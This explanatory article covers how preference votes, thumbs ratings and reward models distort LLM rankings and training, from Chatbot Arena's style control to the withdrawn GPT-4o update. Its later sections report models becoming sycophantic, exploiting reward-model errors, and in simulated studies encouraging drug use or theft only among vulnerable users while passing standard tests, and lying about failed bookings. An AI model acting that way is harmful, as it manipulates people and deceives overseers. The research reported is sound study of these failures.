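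Arena prompts also repeat. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% in an average month, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. They also cite an analysis of 33,000 released Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

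Frequent voters can influence which style the ranking rewards in the same way. The most active 1% of Arena's voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Suppose these voters chose the more heavily formatted answer 70% of the time and everyone else was indifferent. That answer would win 54% of all votes, an advantage of 31 Elo points. Giving every identifier equal weight would reduce the advantage to about 1 point. The 70% is invented, so the calculation shows only how much influence such a group could have. Arena's limit on repeated prompts and its separate leaderboards address the first two problems, but neither changes the weight of a frequent voter.

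### Scores that favour models with more mistakes

The counting method was clearly at fault in one score on Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. That score, steerability, originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Suppose model A makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 1, while model B makes 20 and fixes 16. B would score 80% and A 50%, even though A got 98 turns right the first time. A's score would also be based on only two mistakes.

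On 30 September 2026, Arena began to score every turn it could judge, explaining that the newest models need fewer corrections and that the old score gave them no credit for this. In October it made a similar change to a score for command-line use, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong. Many models changed position as a result. The fix was to count successes as well, which didn't require asking users anything new.

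### Training on Arena's conversations

To find out how much a company gains from Arena's data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The versions differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
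|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so the gain is far too large to be due to chance. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that models learn skills specific to Arena from Arena data.

The experiment shows only that Arena data helps a model give answers to Arena-like prompts that an AI judge prefers. A multiple-choice exam can't show whether the model also became better at open-ended questions elsewhere, which would be a real improvement. Testing it on users' questions from another service would have shown whether the gains extended beyond Arena-like prompts.

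Weighting Arena's votes differently would not have changed this result, because the models learned from the conversations, not the leaderboard's scores. Sharing the data more evenly would reduce one company's advantage over another, but every company would still have a reason to train for Arena's prompts.

### Llama 4 Maverick and style control

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version that people could not download took second place on Arena. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's announcement, which Willison also quoted, had attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, changed its policy and added the released version,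 which came 32nd according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had tested many private variants, but luck in choosing among 27 of them would add only about 13 points, too little to explain the gap between 32nd place and second. More votes would have confirmed the experimental version's lead, because voters did prefer its answers. It is still unclear what they liked about them.

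Arena's tool for this is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \frac{x_k(A) - x_k(B)}{x_k(A) + x_k(B)}$$

Here $x_k$ is the answer's length or its number of headers, bold phrases or lists, and the researchers also normalise each *z*. The fit can separate style from strength because the same two models produce answers of different relative lengths in different battles. Without the normalisation, answers of 600 and 400 words have a *z* of 0.2. If the coefficient *γ* for length were 1, the longer answer would have a 35-point Elo advantage, which style control would no longer credit to the model.

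Length mattered most. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version ranked 32nd, so length and formatting probably account for only part of the customised version's gain.

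Tone may account for more of raters' preferences. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of each answer, then added tone and emoji count to the fit. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Both analyses are observational. A longer answer may win because it contains an explanation that the shorter one lacks, and style control would then remove credit for a real strength. The effects also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley-Terry model after noticing that style affected search votes differently. Style control changes what is estimated from the same votes, so its effect doesn't depend on how many votes an item has.

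### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from training without the new signal, so the role of the thumbs ratings is plausible but not demonstrated.

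Combining two rewards is also a form of aggregation. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 1 higher on the thumbs reward. The frank answer wins if the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, and the flattering one wins if the weight is 0.6. More thumbs ratings would make the measured difference more precise without changing the winner. A smaller weight might have prevented GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, announced plans to give long-term satisfaction a heavy weight.

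OpenAI's small user trials of the update went well, but they had the same weakness as its training because they partly measured the same thumbs ratings. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trials liked it.

Thumbs ratings have a further problem, because most people never click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user likes a response from whether the user acts on it. The chance of seeing a positive signal is

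$$P(\text{likes it}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{likes it})$$

Suppose 60% of users like each of two answers, but 10% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up after the flattering one and 5% after the plain one. The flattering answer then collects twice as many thumbs-up. Dividing each count by its click rate would correct for this and make the counts equal, but someone first has to estimate the click rates, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they differed in this way.

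Ignoring user feedback would also have a drawback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise responses with and without users' feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges often preferred the versions that had not fixed it.

### When the reward rises but engagement falls

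Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a sequence of 15 social chat models trained to keep users engaged. It shows over-optimisation more directly, because the developers tested most new versions on live users. A reward model trained on user conversations ranked version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but engagement among active users then fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also spiked.

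A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had given version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. The developers concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and they now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning. They also try to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and engagement rose again, although the developers had also changed the training data and annotation guidelines.

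A separate experiment tested whether counting the labels differently would help. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and the developers trained reward models on different selections of the labels. The table gives accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed:

| Labels used in training | Model that scores one response | Model that compares two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 67.1% |
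| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The choice of labels made a difference of less than one point, so more annotators per pair probably would not have saved version 12. Its developers needed fresh evidence about the new kinds of answers that training had produced.

### Harm to a small group of users

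An average rating can rise while the model serves a few users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as using drugs or stealing. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a vulnerable minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged the urges.

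Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from cues in their background descriptions. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Random checks could also miss the problem, since a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable user.

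Giving the vulnerable users' ratings less weight would not have helped. The model's average reward is

$$0.98\,R_{\text{others}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can maximise reward for each separately, so the best response to a vulnerable user is the same whether that group's weight is 0.02 or 0.002. In the experiments, the effect showed little sign of fading as the group became smaller. The weights would matter if the model couldn't tell users apart, because encouraging everyone would then please 2% and displease the rest. A reward model that never sees a user's background might prevent this targeting, but it would also prevent useful personalisation. Williams and colleagues didn't test such a model.

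The training went wrong because it treated a vulnerable person's approval as evidence of good advice. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training mixture. Filtering out conversations that an AI judge flagged as harmful worked better in some settings, but in another, a chatbot that had been lying about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead. All the users were simulated, so the study shows what this kind of training can do but not how often it happens with real people.

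### Sycophancy in preference data

Paid annotators and volunteers might also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets, using a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. They also classified the user's claims, because agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophantic. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

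| User's claim | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it concerns valid claims. It can still cause problems if a reward model learns to favour agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking each kind of claim separately and reweighting the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction.

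Reweighting could help with Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. Giving those comparisons more weight would teach the reward model to value correction. It can't do the same for these Arena votes. Raters there favoured agreement with valid and invalid claims alike, so every weighted average of the two favours it as well. (Some of the figures may be imprecise. A category needed only just over 100 examples to be listed, and at that size the standard error is about 7 points.)

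Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences in raters and collection methods partly explain the results, although the datasets' prompts differ too. They also found sycophancy without new training. Across 14 finished models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

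Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models that had learned from such data, using questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as their theory predicts.

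Their theory assumes unlimited preference data, so collecting more labels would not fix the problem it describes. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. When agreeing answers all score Δ higher than corrections, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is Δ. Applying it requires software that can detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the model could learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

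They also conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistakes in those prompts. A developer could test this by having a second group judge the same pairs of answers.
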